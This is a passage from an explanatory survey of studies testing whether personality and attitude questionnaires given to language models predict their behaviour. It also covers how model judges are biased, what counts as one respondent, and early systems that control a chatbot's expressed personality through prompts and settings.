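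The last column corrects for unreliability with the attenuation formula. For verbosity, the self-reports had a reliability of .994 and the human ratings .31, so the two would correlate only √(.994 × .31) = .56 even if they measured exactly the same thing. Dividing the observed correlation of .40 by this maximum gives a corrected correlation of .71, which is high but very uncertain. The margin of error for the .40 runs from −.18 to .70, which becomes −.32 to 1.25 after the same correction, although no true correlation can be higher than 1.

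For the other four factors, the correction makes little difference. Guardedness is the most striking case because people's ratings of it were the most reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as 1.98 standard deviations less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it 1.92 standard deviations more guarded than average.

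Counting words gave a similar result without any raters. Self-reported verbosity correlated only .12 with the length of a model's replies, .26 with the number of disclaimers and .35 with the number of offers to continue. The questionnaire therefore didn't show which models wrote the most, though it may have shown which ones added unrequested material.

The weak correlations could partly come from the choice of requests. Only four of the 20 requests were meant to bring out each factor, and a request for restaurant recommendations gives a model little reason to refuse. On the four requests that Contreras had chosen for guardedness, self-reports correlated .35 with people's ratings instead of −.14. But the .35 comes from very few ratings, and the average correlation over all five factors was no better when each factor was judged only on its own four requests (.01).

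The format of the questions also mattered. Contreras measured the same habits with statements and with scenarios, and the two sets of scores were almost unrelated (average correlation −.07). If two questionnaires about the same habits rank the models differently, at least one of them must be a poor guide to behaviour.

An earlier version of the study reported a positive correlation for guardedness. Contreras found that this version had averaged the items without reversing those that counted against a factor. Correcting the error removed that result but did not change the main conclusion.

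### Bias in model judges

Researchers often use language models to rate other models' replies because human raters are slow and expensive. These judges have known biases. They tend to give higher ratings to longer answers and to answers from their own model family, and the order of two answers can affect which one they choose. Using several judges can't remove a bias they all share.

Contreras found two signs of such a bias. The judges' ratings of verbosity correlated .87 with the number of words in a model's replies, compared with .44 for people's ratings. Much of this gap probably comes from noise in people's ratings, rather than from people taking more than length into account. Their ratings had a reliability of only .31, and correcting for this with the attenuation formula raises their correlation with length to .44/√.31 = .79, not far below the judges' figure.

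The other sign concerns responsiveness, the factor closest to helpfulness. Self-reports correlated .53 with the model judges' ratings but only .18 with people's. Correcting for noise in people's ratings raises the .18 to .26, still below .53. A researcher who had used only model judges might have concluded that the questionnaire was valid.

To test whether judges and self-reports share something that people's ratings lack, Contreras first assumed the opposite. Suppose all three measures reflect a single quality, with strengths a (self-reports), b (people) and c (judges), and otherwise contain only unrelated errors. Their correlations are then ab, ac and bc. Multiplying the two that involve the judges gives

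ac × bc = ab × c²

Since c² can't be more than 1, the correlation between self-reports and people's ratings should be at least .53 × .59 = .31. The observed .18 is lower, but with only 25 models the shortfall could be due to chance. The difference between .53 and .18 was just significant (p = .04), but would not have been after correction for testing five factors.

The link between self-reports and judges' ratings did not weaken when Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks. One explanation is that models learn in training what a helpful assistant sounds like, and use this standard both to describe themselves and to judge others. The evidence for this is only suggestive, but the possibility is a good reason to check model judges' ratings against people's.

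Sophie Körner, Sarah Osterholz and Boris Egloff also compared how people and chatbots rate personality, this time from self-descriptions. Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* summarises their study, which appeared in *Scientific Reports* in November 2026. Seventy people and seven models, including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, filled in questionnaires in German and answered open questions about their interests, hopes and behaviour under stress. Each model did so ten times, so there were 140 texts. Ten people and six chatbots then rated the writers' personalities.

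On the questionnaires, the models described themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than the people did. Human raters also scored the models' texts higher than the people's on every trait, especially emotional stability. The models therefore presented themselves in much the same way on the questionnaires and in free text.

However, both the questionnaires and the texts are self-descriptions, so their agreement doesn't show how the models behave. The human raters also correctly judged whether a person or a model had written a text 83 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the chatbots. The human raters may therefore have rated some texts as calm because they expected a machine to be calm. The chatbots rated people's openness and self-esteem higher than the human raters did, so replacing human raters with chatbots would change the scores.

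### Intentions instead of traits

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), led by three of the researchers who worked on *The Personality Illusion*, questions the earlier study's choice of questionnaire. It argues that broad traits are unsuited to predicting specific acts and that intentions work better. According to the theory of planned behaviour, people's actions depend on their intentions, which in turn depend on their attitude to the act, the social pressure they perceive and how much control they think they have. In people, intentions correlate with behaviour at about .47.

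The researchers therefore wrote questions about the tasks themselves. For example, they might ask a model whether it intends to turn over cards carefully in a particular game, rather than whether it is cautious in general. They gave 11 models these questions, the Big Five Inventory and the same four kinds of task as in the earlier study. Each set of task questions came in two opposite versions, such as one about avoiding losses and one about seeking gains.

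When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the answers correlated .40 on average with behaviour in the risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy tasks. Even the most predictive Big Five trait for each task correlated only .06 or .07 with behaviour. Three of the 88 combinations of model, task and trait were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about four.

Including the implicit bias task lowers the average from .40 to .25, because the correlation on that task was −.59. Models that stated a stronger intention to avoid bias made more stereotyped matches. The researchers had predicted a negative correlation and counted it as support for the theory, since people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. But the models' result differs from the typical human one, since people's stated and implicit attitudes usually have a weak positive correlation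 of about .15 to .25.

A correlation within one conversation is also hard to interpret. If a model has just agreed that it should defer to others when uncertain, that answer is still in its prompt when the user disagrees with it. The model may defer only because that is consistent with the earlier text. GPT-3's values changed for a similar reason when Miotto and colleagues included its earlier answers in the prompt. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the questions and the task in separate conversations. The table gives the results for the scale that best predicted each behaviour.

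| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of self-reports | Consistency of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .81 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | .59 | −.02 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .23 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .52 | .98 |

The last two columns show how closely a model's answers and behaviour in the shared conversation matched those in the separate conversations. For sycophancy, the models described themselves fairly consistently across the two, but their behaviour in one was unrelated to their behaviour in the other. This suggests that the questions had influenced the behaviour in the first version of the test, since the models' answers no longer predicted their behaviour once the questions were removed from the prompt.

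The link for honesty mostly held. A model's attitude to stating its confidence accurately still predicted how it handled confidence in a new conversation. The negative link for implicit bias also held, which the researchers attribute to training that shapes both what models say about bias and the associations they make. For risk-taking, both correlations were low, and the difference between them could be due to chance.

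The simple average for honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking falls from .45 to .19. The second figure matters more to a developer, who would give a model the questions once and want to predict how it later behaves with users who have never seen them. It is also the fairer comparison with people, who usually state an intention some time before acting on it. The researchers' conclusion that models reach the human level applies only to the shared conversation.

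Only two of the 11 models had clearly positive correlations in separate conversations. Claude 4.5 Haiku's correlation fell from .75 to .65, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from .38 to .66. The correlation for Qwen3 235B, which had fitted the human pattern best in the earlier study, fell from .72 to −.14.

These correlations may be less certain than they look. Each comes from 54 runs of a single model, 27 with each version of the questions. If a model's responses depend mainly on the version, the 54 runs amount to a comparison of two conditions rather than 54 independent observations.

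Kocielnik and colleagues also tried 30 persona descriptions to see whether a clear identity would make models more consistent. Self-reports became more stable between conversations in 75 per cent of the combinations of model and task, but the personas did not bring behaviour into line with the self-reports. The correlation between the two rose only from −.07 to .09 for sycophancy and fell from .53 to .38 for honesty, and none of the nine models that had lost the link regained it. A company that gives its chatbot a persona may therefore get a more consistent self-description without a matching change in behaviour.

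### Replies to everyday questions

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used 104 real questions that people had put to chatbots, advice columns or Reddit, such as whether to invite a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend. These are much closer to what most people use chatbots for than card games and word-matching tasks are. The Value Portrait dataset supplies five possible replies to each question. In an earlier study, 681 people had rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking, and had also answered personality and values questionnaires. A reply was labelled with a trait if its similarity ratings correlated at least .30 with the raters' scores on that trait.

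The researchers did not ask eight downloadable models to choose a reply. They calculated how probable each model was to write it:

trait score = average over questions of log P(reply with that trait | question)

If a question had several replies with the same trait, the researchers averaged those first. A high score for agreeableness means the model gives relatively high probabilities to the replies that agreeable people identify with. The prewritten replies were plausible for the models. When the researchers mixed the five replies to a question with ten the model had written, the most probable of the five typically ranked fourth out of 15.

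They then ranked the five traits from strongest to weakest for each model and compared the rankings from different methods. Rankings from the long and short versions of the Big Five Inventory had an average correlation of .77. Rankings from the replies correlated only .26 with the long version and .11 with the short one. A ranking of five traits is crude, and correlations with the long version for individual models ranged from −.50 to .90. The results for ten values were similar, as two questionnaires correlated .74 with each other but only about .30 with the replies.

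Evidence from the people in the dataset suggests that the replies are related to what the questionnaires measure. Their questionnaire scores predicted which replies they would find similar to their own thinking, even when the researchers had worked out the links between scores and replies from other participants. Models' self-descriptions mostly had no such relationship to the replies.

Song, Choi and colleagues suggest that models recognise what a questionnaire item measures. An item about having a forgiving nature is more obviously about agreeableness than a reply about the cinema outing is. When the researchers asked models whether an item or reply measured a given trait or value, the average F-measure was .83 for the long Big Five Inventory and .09 for the replies. A model that recognises agreeableness items can answer them all in the same favourable way without tending to write agreeable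 replies.

To test this, the researchers rewrote the items so that the trait was less obvious. "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". An item's trait explained 49 per cent of the variation in the models' answers to the original questionnaire, but 24 per cent after the rewrite. Random trait labels would be expected to explain 9 per cent. The drop occurred in all eight models. Recognition probably explains part of it, but the new wording also describes more extreme behaviour, and people might answer such items less consistently too.

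The researchers found no sign that the models favoured replies with the same trait across questions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a reply's probability also depends on its length and wording. Its log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so long replies are normally less probable than short ones, and unusual words lower the probability further. The gap between questionnaires and replies remained when the researchers averaged over tokens to remove the effect of length, but differences in wording could still hide a modest tendency towards a trait such as agreeableness.

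Personas also affected the questionnaire answers and the replies differently. The researchers told seven of the models to answer as a man or a woman, a younger or older person, someone on the left or right, or someone with more or less education. They compared the changes in the models' values with differences between the real groups in the European Social Survey, using a measure that is 1 when two patterns have the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The average was .60 for the longer values questionnaire and −.03 for the replies. The personas changed the replies, but not in the way the real groups differ. Social scientists who use such personas in place of survey participants could therefore get realistic questionnaire answers from models whose advice doesn't reflect the group.

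### Tests of sexism, racism and morality

Researchers have found the same problem outside personality, in areas where a misleading score could do more harm. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, and paired each questionnaire with a realistic task.

| Questionnaire | Task | Sign of the attitude |
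|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent Sexism Inventory | Write reference letters for men and women | Different use of stereotyped words for the two sexes |
| Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale | Recommend neighbourhoods to people moving to a large American city | Better-off neighbourhoods for white users than for Black users |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | Give advice on a moral dilemma | Advice that favours a value such as care or authority |

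Some of the usual checks gave good results. When the researchers rephrased the items, most models kept their answers about as often as 150 people did. The questionnaires also correlated with each other much as they do in people. For example, models with higher sexism scores had higher racism scores (.47), and those that valued fairness more tended to score lower on hostile sexism (−.37). But both correlations fall short of the roughly .48 needed for significance with 17 models. Answers changed more when the researchers reversed the order of the answer options. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19 per cent of its answers on the sexism questionnaire, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 28 per cent on the racism one.

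The scores did not predict behaviour in the tasks. The correlations were weakly positive or negative. For sexism and racism they were negative, so models with lower questionnaire scores tended to show more bias in the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score, but the letters it wrote for women often emphasised warmth and kindness, which can count against a candidate for a management job.

Jung and colleagues suggest that openly sexist or racist statements trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. A model trained to reject "Women are too easily offended" may not have learned to describe men and women in the same terms. Within model families, larger models tended to score lower on the racism questionnaire, but their neighbourhood recommendations tended to differ more. Safety training could explain the lower scores. The larger differences may partly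 reflect knowledge, since a model can steer people towards richer areas only if it has learned which areas those are.

The study used one task for each questionnaire, so a different task might have given a different result. The morality results also depend on GPT-4o, which judged whether the advice favoured each value. The researchers assessed the reference letters by counting words and the neighbourhood recommendations by comparing the neighbourhoods' social and economic data. Neither task used a model judge, so a judge's bias can't explain why the questionnaires failed to predict behaviour in these two tasks.

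## Why a model's score does not mean what a person's score means

When a person scores high on extraversion, psychologists take the score to describe a lasting tendency that distinguishes that person from others. They assume that the answers come from one respondent who persists over time, that evidence from outside the questionnaire supports the score, and that the person's extraversion helped cause the answers. Decades of research support each of these assumptions for people, although none holds perfectly, and each needs separate evidence for language models.

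Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare giving a model a personality test to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse, and nobody would declare it dead if the number were 0. The comparison is slightly unfair, because we know that a robot arm has no heart but don't know in advance whether a model has anything like a trait. But it shows that an instrument can return a number even when it doesn't suit the object being measured.

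### What counts as one respondent

A psychologist who tests 300 people has 300 respondents. A researcher who tests a language model could count any of these as one respondent:

- the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that training has fixed
- the weights together with a system prompt, which is roughly what the users of a chatbot meet
- a persona that the model plays
- a single conversation, in which earlier messages influence later answers

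Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers have no agreed answer and often choose without giving a reason. The choice can change the results completely. Suppose 30 models each answer a ten-item extraversion questionnaire as 30 different personas, and do all of this 30 times, with every item in a fresh prompt. After reverse-scoring, each answer is

answer = overall average + effect of the model + effect of the persona + random remainder

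Suppose the three effects have standard deviations of .2, .8 and .6, and so variances of .04, .64 and .36. There are several ways to get 30 rows of data from the 27,000 completed questionnaires. In each case, the correlation between two items is the variance they share divided by their total variance, and alpha follows from that correlation.

| The 30 rows | Variance the items share | Correlation between items | Alpha |
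|---|---|---|---|
| 30 runs of one model with one persona | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 personas played by one model | .64 | .64 | .95 |
| 30 models playing one persona | .04 | .10 | .53 |

The same completed questionnaire could be a row in all three analyses. An alpha of .95 across personas means that the questionnaire distinguishes the personas well, but is no evidence that it distinguishes the models. Alpha is 0 across runs of one model because the runs don't differ in the trait, not because the model answers erratically. Its ten-item average varies between runs with a standard deviation of only .6/√10 = .19, so 30 runs give its mean score to within about .07.

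The same problem would arise if one person took the questionnaire 30 times and their answers varied only because of careless slips. Psychologists rarely face it because they normally compare different people. They also know that one person's day-to-day changes need not follow the five-factor pattern.

In the main example in *Position*, Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 the 60-item Big Five Inventory-2 a hundred times, keeping its earlier answers in the prompt. They had to drop 18 items because GPT-4 answered them identically every time. The item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" had a loading on open-mindedness of .60 among 470 people but .25 among GPT-4's runs, so the trait accounted for 36 per cent of the variation in people's answers and 6 per cent in GPT-4's. They conclude that the item cannot measure GPT-4's personality.

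However, the human loading comes from comparing different people, while the GPT-4 loading comes from comparing runs of one model with the same instructions. If GPT-4 were equally open-minded in every run, that trait could not explain any differences between runs, and the loading should be close to zero. A low loading is therefore expected whether or not the model has the trait. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable. The comparisons across personas and across 244 models, which also did not produce the usual five factors, are better evidence against the questionnaires.

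The choice of respondent also determines the sample size. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review by a psychologist at Yonsei University, warns against analysing 1,000 replies from one model as if they came from 1,000 participants. In the invented example, 30 runs of each of 30 models with one persona give 900 questionnaires. The models account for .53 of the variance in the ten-item averages, so for estimating the average of all such models the questionnaires are worth only

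900 / (1 + (30 − 1) × .53) = 55

independent ones. Even this may be too many, because the models may not be independent of each other. Sühr and colleagues note that a public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them built on very few pretrained ones. A researcher who only wants to know how one model answers one prompt can treat the separate runs as independent, but the result then applies only to that model and prompt.

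### What "lasting" means for a model

A trait is a lasting tendency, so psychologists test people again after some time. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) gives retest correlations of .76 to .84 over eight weeks for the Big Five Inventory-2. During those weeks people have been in different moods and have forgotten most of their earlier answers, so the agreement is evidence of a lasting tendency. Two runs of a model have no such interval between them. In Lin's workflow, retesting a model therefore serves a different purpose, measuring how much its answers vary for the same input. They can vary even at temperature 0, because of rounding in the calculations and changes in the provider's systems.

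Developers can also replace a model without changing its name, so evidence about one version may not apply to the next. Within a long conversation, a model may contradict its earlier answers as recent messages come to outweigh older ones. People change too, but they normally change slowly and keep their memories. Anyone who claims that a model has a stable trait has to specify whether it is stable across runs, conversations, prompts or versions.

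### What the score is checked against

A program that recognises personality from essays learns from an outside source, the students' questionnaire scores. Such scores partly agree with ratings by people who know the respondents, and they predict some behaviour and life outcomes. None of these links is strong, but each supports the scores with evidence from a separate source.

A model's answers to a questionnaire about itself are the only evidence of its personality unless researchers also observe its behaviour or ask others to rate it. When researchers have done this, the model's answers have mostly matched the other evidence poorly. Han and colleagues found this with psychological tasks, and Contreras found it with everyday requests.

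Some researchers compare a model's average scores with people's instead. Sühr and colleagues object that this test is too easy to pass, citing the psychologist Paul Meehl's demand that a good test put a theory in "grave danger". In one human reference sample, average trait scores ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 on a five-point scale. A model that gives the same answer to every item on a balanced scale scores 3, which falls within that range. If a model's scores differ from the human average, a researcher can still say that it has a different personality, so neither similar nor different scores could count against the claim that the model has traits.

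Persona prompts supply a known answer because the researcher chose the trait. But as Lin notes, a prompt that specifies the task too closely may measure how well a model follows instructions instead of how it tends to behave.

Lin uses a stricter definition of validity from Denny Borsboom and colleagues, as do Sühr and colleagues. Under this definition, a test validly measures an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations alone can't establish this. Sühr and colleagues use working memory to show how long establishing it can take. Psychologists proposed working memory as separate from short-term memory in 1974, and experiments over the following decades established that the two are connected but distinct. Researchers have been giving personality questionnaires to language models only since 2022, so the lack of proof that models have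 traits is not yet strong evidence that they don't.

The causal half of the definition may be easier to test in models than in people. Researchers can retrain a model or alter its weights, then check whether its scores and behaviour both change as a theory predicts.

Some measures do predict behaviour. Lin describes a study by Ma and colleagues that adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how readily people associate concepts, to measure how positively models treat 5,000 neutral words. The scores correlated above .85 with the sentiment of text the models wrote. The test and the outcome both concern positivity, first in the model's associations and then in its wording, so a high correlation is less surprising here than it would be between a broad trait and a new task. The data may support only a narrow, testable claim about positive wording.

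It can also be hard to decide which behaviour a trait should predict. Lin cites simulations of Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an authority tells participants to give a learner electric shocks. Models prompted to be highly agreeable disobeyed much earlier than those with no personality prompt, and many stopped before the learner showed distress. Lin treats this as reversing the expected link between agreeableness and obedience. But agreeableness includes concern for others as well as willingness to go along with them, so refusing to hurt the learner could equally count as agreeable. Psychologists face the same ambiguity with people, but they can compare many more kinds of evidence.

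### How the answer arises

A person rating the statement "I worry about things" can draw on memories of worrying. Those memories may be selective, and the person may want to make a good impression, but the worrying itself can influence the answer. A model's answer comes from the probabilities it assigns to the next token. Lin uses "mechanistic substitution" for cases where an answer comes from a different process than the interpretation of the score requires. Human anxiety, for example, involves experience of time, a persisting self and a body that can be harmed, and nobody has established that current language models have these.

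This objection is stronger for some traits than for others. Talkativeness and orderliness can be defined entirely by visible behaviour, so a model could be talkative in a useful sense without any human-like experience. The statement "I worry about things" is harder to translate into behaviour.

Models' training data also includes test items, which Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, call "data contamination". Popular personality questionnaires are online, along with their scoring keys and thousands of articles about them. A model can therefore learn that two items belong to openness because many pages list them together. Its answers to those items may then agree even if nothing in its behaviour corresponds to openness.

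Lin notes that consistent answers to familiar questionnaires can become inconsistent when the wording and context change. For example, on one variant of a test of whether models understand other people's beliefs, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5 per cent to 0 when an object was on a box instead of in it. To detect contamination, Lin recommends comparing differently worded versions of an item that have the same meaning. If the answers differ systematically, the model may have been recalling the familiar version. The new wording may also have changed the meaning slightly, so it helps to check that people answer both versions alike.

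People can also know about a personality test before they take it. Psychology students learn about the Big Five, and job applicants can look up which answers employers prefer. But few people have read both a questionnaire's scoring key and much of the research on typical answers.

Training also shapes how models describe themselves. A model may learn to call itself considerate from some examples and learn how to handle a difficult user from others, so its self-description may not match its behaviour. People also learn to describe themselves, partly from what parents and friends tell them, but if someone claims to be punctual and keeps arriving late, other people are likely to point it out. A chatbot's weights normally don't change when its behaviour contradicts its self-description in a conversation.

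### Replacing human tests

Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using human tests to evaluate AI and develop tests for AI systems instead. They would base these tests on the ways models actually differ. Anxiety and trust might be meaningless for models, which might also have traits that make no sense for people. They also worry that a high score on a professional exam may encourage people to trust a chatbot too much, and that talk of a chatbot's personality may help a company shift blame for harm from itself to its product.

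A questionnaire doesn't keep its validity when the respondents change, but writing new items solves only part of the problem. Even the questionnaire that Contreras wrote for models didn't predict how people rated the models' replies. The difficulty must therefore lie partly in self-report, and a new test that asks models to describe themselves could fail for the same reason. Lee and colleagues avoided self-description by asking models to choose between pieces of advice, but choosing among four prepared options still differs from ordinary use.

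AI-specific tests also need a defined population. Sühr and colleagues list how to define it as an open problem, along with what would count as a representative sample and how a test could stay valid while models change so quickly. A test calibrated on 2026 models might need to be recalibrated for 2027 models.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

In Lin's dual-validity framework, what researchers want to conclude from a test matters more than where the test comes from. The framework combines two questions that psychologists usually treat separately: whether a score means what it is supposed to mean, and whether a study justifies its conclusions about cause and effect. Stronger claims need more evidence. The table applies the framework's four levels to anxiety.

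| Use of the model | Example of a claim | Main evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Research tool | The model identifies anxious posts as well as trained people do | Agreement with people's labels on posts that played no part in writing the prompt |
| Description of the model | The model tends to write in an anxious way | Consistency across runs and wordings, the expected factor structure, and links to other behaviour |
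| Simulation of people | The model's answers match those of American adults | Also similar averages, spread and correlations, and measurement invariance for comparing scores |
| Model of the mind | The model's workings help explain human anxiety | Also experiments that change the model's internal workings |

The framework explains why a model can be useful for estimating people's traits even if its own questionnaire scores mean little. When GPT-4 rates a Facebook user, it is a research tool, and its rating can be checked against the user's own questionnaire answers. That check doesn't show whether GPT-4's ratings of itself are valid, because those are claims about the model.

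Lin's workflow turns the framework into six stages: define the goal, build and validate the measure, design the experiment, run and document it, analyse the results, and report them within their limits. Researchers can decide in advance how precise a score should be and repeat the test until they reach that precision. For a 95 per cent margin of ±0.2 on a five-point scale, they need about

(1.96 × standard deviation between runs / 0.2)²

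runs, or 24 if the standard deviation is .5. This makes the average for one prompt and model version precise, but says nothing about whether the test is valid.

The workflow also has a rule for naming what a test measures. If a model organises its answers carefully, researchers should call this something like a "response-organization tendency". They may call it "conscientiousness-analogous" if they can argue that it plays a similar role to the human trait, and "conscientiousness" only if they have shown that the measurements are equivalent. The names are clumsy, but they discourage readers from assuming that a model with well-organised answers will also check its work.

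Lin agrees with Sühr and colleagues that giving models human tests and comparing the results with human data is the wrong starting point, but allows researchers to adapt human questionnaires if they validate the result. Gregory Serapio-García, who led the study that tested human questionnaires on 18 models, warns in Gates Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable but behave aggressively in real-world tasks when given the same prompts. Researchers still disagree about whether human traits are a good first guess at how models differ. One way to find out is to test whether a measure based on a human trait predicts a model's new behaviour better than a simple record of the model's habits does.

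### Traits of a character

Another view is that traits belong to the characters a model plays, not to the model itself. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds set out this role-play account in *Nature* in 2023. They compare a chatbot to someone playing twenty questions without having chosen an object. When a model plays the game, it ends by naming an object that fits its earlier answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that fits just as well. Similarly, a conversation narrows down the characters the model could be playing without necessarily settling on one.

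The account explains why persona prompts change questionnaire scores so much, and why models without instruction tuning, which have no trained assistant character, answered so inconsistently. It also suggests treating the respondent as a character in a particular context rather than as the model's weights. A person plays roles too, and may be lively with friends and reserved at work, but remembers being in both roles.

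The account's weakness is that it can fit almost any result. When Han and colleagues used prompts to make models more agreeable, the models described themselves as more agreeable but gave in to users about as often as before. One could still say that each model was playing a character that understood itself poorly. To test the account, researchers need a way to identify the character that doesn't depend on what it says. Research on models' internal activity may provide one. The Stochastic Parrot's *The Assistant Axis* (2026) covers work in which Anthropic mapped the helpful assistant persona in three models from other developers. If researchers can measure how close a model is to that persona, they can check whether it is equally close while answering a questionnaire and while doing a task.

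### Personality as users perceive it

Companies that design chatbots may not need to settle whether a model has traits. TechNews' *AI 跑分不再是唯一，科技巨頭新戰場* (2026), which relays a *Forbes* report, describes a model's personality and way of working with people as a central issue in product design. In the lens model, this is personality perception, and the right standard is how users perceive the chatbot. A chatbot designed to be warm has failed if most users find it cold, regardless of its questionnaire answers.

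Research that Lin cites supports using people's impressions for this purpose. In task-based conversations, chatbots' self-reported traits correlated only weakly with the traits users perceived, except for agreeableness. Perceived traits were also more closely related than self-reported ones to how users rated the interaction. But the same users rated both the chatbot's traits and the interaction, so a helpful answer may have led them to rate the chatbot as more pleasant.

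Ye and colleagues use "construct" to mean a systematic pattern in a language model's responses, and make no claim about an inner psychological state. They argue that measuring such patterns is useful for safety and user experience regardless. This definition avoids the question of whether a model really feels anxious, but researchers still have to show that a pattern seen in one set of conversations appears in others.

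Scoring a model's outputs directly avoids self-report. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) introduces software that measures traits in models' replies. One of its motivating examples is an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that drew criticism for its long, emoji-filled answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, also scores outputs directly in AA-PersonalityBench, released in October 2026.

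*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, applies the same approach to behaviour that may help or harm users. It defines 809 measures, each with an observable criterion and a judgement about whether the behaviour is desirable. A language model scores simulated conversations against these criteria. Ten models took part in 48,540 conversations, six per model for each measure. The models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7 per cent of evaluations, but avoided undesirable behaviour in only 53.1 per cent.

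The researchers also checked the model judge against human experts. The judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3 per cent of the reviewed cases, with a kappa of .667, which implies that they would have agreed by chance in about half. A model's self-report lacks this kind of outside check. But six conversations are too few for a precise score on any one measure, and the ranking of the models changed with the choice of benchmarks, the age of the simulated users and the weight given to each measure. Direct scoring can show what a model did in the conversations tested. To call the result a trait, researchers would also have to show that it predicts what the model does in other kinds of conversation.

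## Using trait measures to control a model's personality

A developer who wants to make a chatbot warmer needs a way to measure whether a change has worked, and a flawed measure can lead to a flawed chatbot. For example, a developer who keeps whichever prompt gives the highest agreeableness score on a questionnaire may end up with a model that describes itself as agreeable but treats users no better than before. Researchers have judged their attempts to control a model's personality with questionnaires that the model answers about itself, classifiers trained on people's writing, language models acting as judges, and human raters.

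### Turning word cues into settings

The first of these systems grew out of research on recognising people's traits. *PERSONAGE* (Mairesse and Walker, 2007) used word cues from that research to make a program sound extraverted or introverted. The program recommends and compares restaurants in New York. It starts from a plan that contains a claim, such as that Le Marais is the best, and facts about the food, service, atmosphere and price. Twenty-nine settings control how it puts the plan into words. Mairesse and Walker based the values for each personality on published findings and some hypotheses of their own.

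| Finding | Setting | Effect on the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Extraverts talk more | Verbosity | Includes more of the facts |
| Extraverts are more positive | Content polarity | Favours good points over bad ones |
| Extraverts refer to themselves more | Self-references | "I am sure you would like" the restaurant, not a bare verdict |
| Introverts use more negations | Negation | "Nice" becomes "not nasty" |
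| Introverts have a richer vocabulary | Word frequency | Chooses rarer words |

Mairesse and Walker saw several reasons why this might fail. The correlations were weak. Most also came from self-reports by people writing essays or chatting, whereas the program had to influence how a listener perceived a single recommendation. Changing many settings together helps with the weak correlations, since weak cues can add up.

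Three expert judges imagined that a friend had made each recommendation and answered two questions about the friend's extraversion, on a scale from 1 to 7. "Err... it seems to me that Le Marais isn't as bad as the others" scored 1.83, while two recommendations with extraverted settings scored 6.00 and 6.17. Overall, the judges could tell the introverted recommendations from the extraverted ones. The researchers also generated recommendations with random settings and trained a statistical model to predict the judges' ratings, so that the program could pick the output whose predicted rating was closest to a target. The model predicted the ratings about as well as a human judge.

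Length may explain part of the effect. Both introverted examples in the paper are a single short sentence, while the three examples with random settings are much longer and all scored above 5. Listeners also judged people who talked more to be more extraverted in Mairesse and colleagues' recordings.

*Trainable Generation of Personality Traits* (2011), by Mairesse and Walker, presents a later version that learned its settings from human ratings. The *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) reports that this version accepts target scores for all five traits, but that readers differed considerably over which personality a text showed.

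Ratings also depend on who else is in the conversation. *M2D* (2017) describes a program that turns stories into dialogues between a speaker with an introverted or extraverted style and a neutral speaker. Raters identified the intended personality 88 per cent of the time. But in 53 per cent of trials they also attributed a personality to the neutral speaker, and 88 per cent of those attributions were the opposite of the other speaker's personality. A chatbot could therefore seem outgoing only because the rater has just seen a quiet one.

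### From a trait word to a description

Large language models have no setting for verbosity or negation, but they follow instructions. Jiang and colleagues developed a personality test for these models and a method of controlling their personality. The test, the Machine Personality Inventory, takes its items from existing human questionnaires and comes in versions with 120 and about 1,000 items. Each item is a statement about the model, such as "You feel comfortable around people", with five response options from "Very Accurate" to "Very Inaccurate".

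The researchers also computed how much each model's scores varied across the items for each trait. They took a spread as low as the average person's, about 1.0, as a sign of a stable personality. Alpaca 7B met this standard, with spreads from .87 to 1.08. The researchers concluded that GPT-3.5 met it too, but its spreads ranged from 1.22 to 1.76. On three of the five traits, its answers varied more than those of GPT-NeoX, which they classed as lacking a stable personality.

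Their method of control, Personality Prompting, builds a description in three steps:

1. The researcher writes a simple prompt that names the trait, such as "You are an extraversive person."
2. The researcher replaces the name with words that psychologists use for the trait, such as "talkative", "outgoing" and "energetic". For the low end of a trait, a language model supplies the opposites.
3. The model itself expands these words into a short portrait of such a person.

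The portrait then precedes each question. The table gives GPT-3.5's scores on the 120-item test when the researchers tried to raise each trait. For the third column, a search program chose three words per trait based on how they affected answers to a short questionnaire.

| Trait | No personality prompt | Trait name | Searched words | Full portrait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.50 | 4.12 | 4.08 | 4.54 |
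| Conscientiousness | 3.83 | 4.96 | 5.00 | 4.92 |
| Extraversion | 4.00 | 4.58 | 4.54 | 4.58 |
| Agreeableness | 3.58 | 4.46 | 4.50 | 5.00 |
| Neuroticism | 3.12 | 2.83 | 2.75 | 3.75 |

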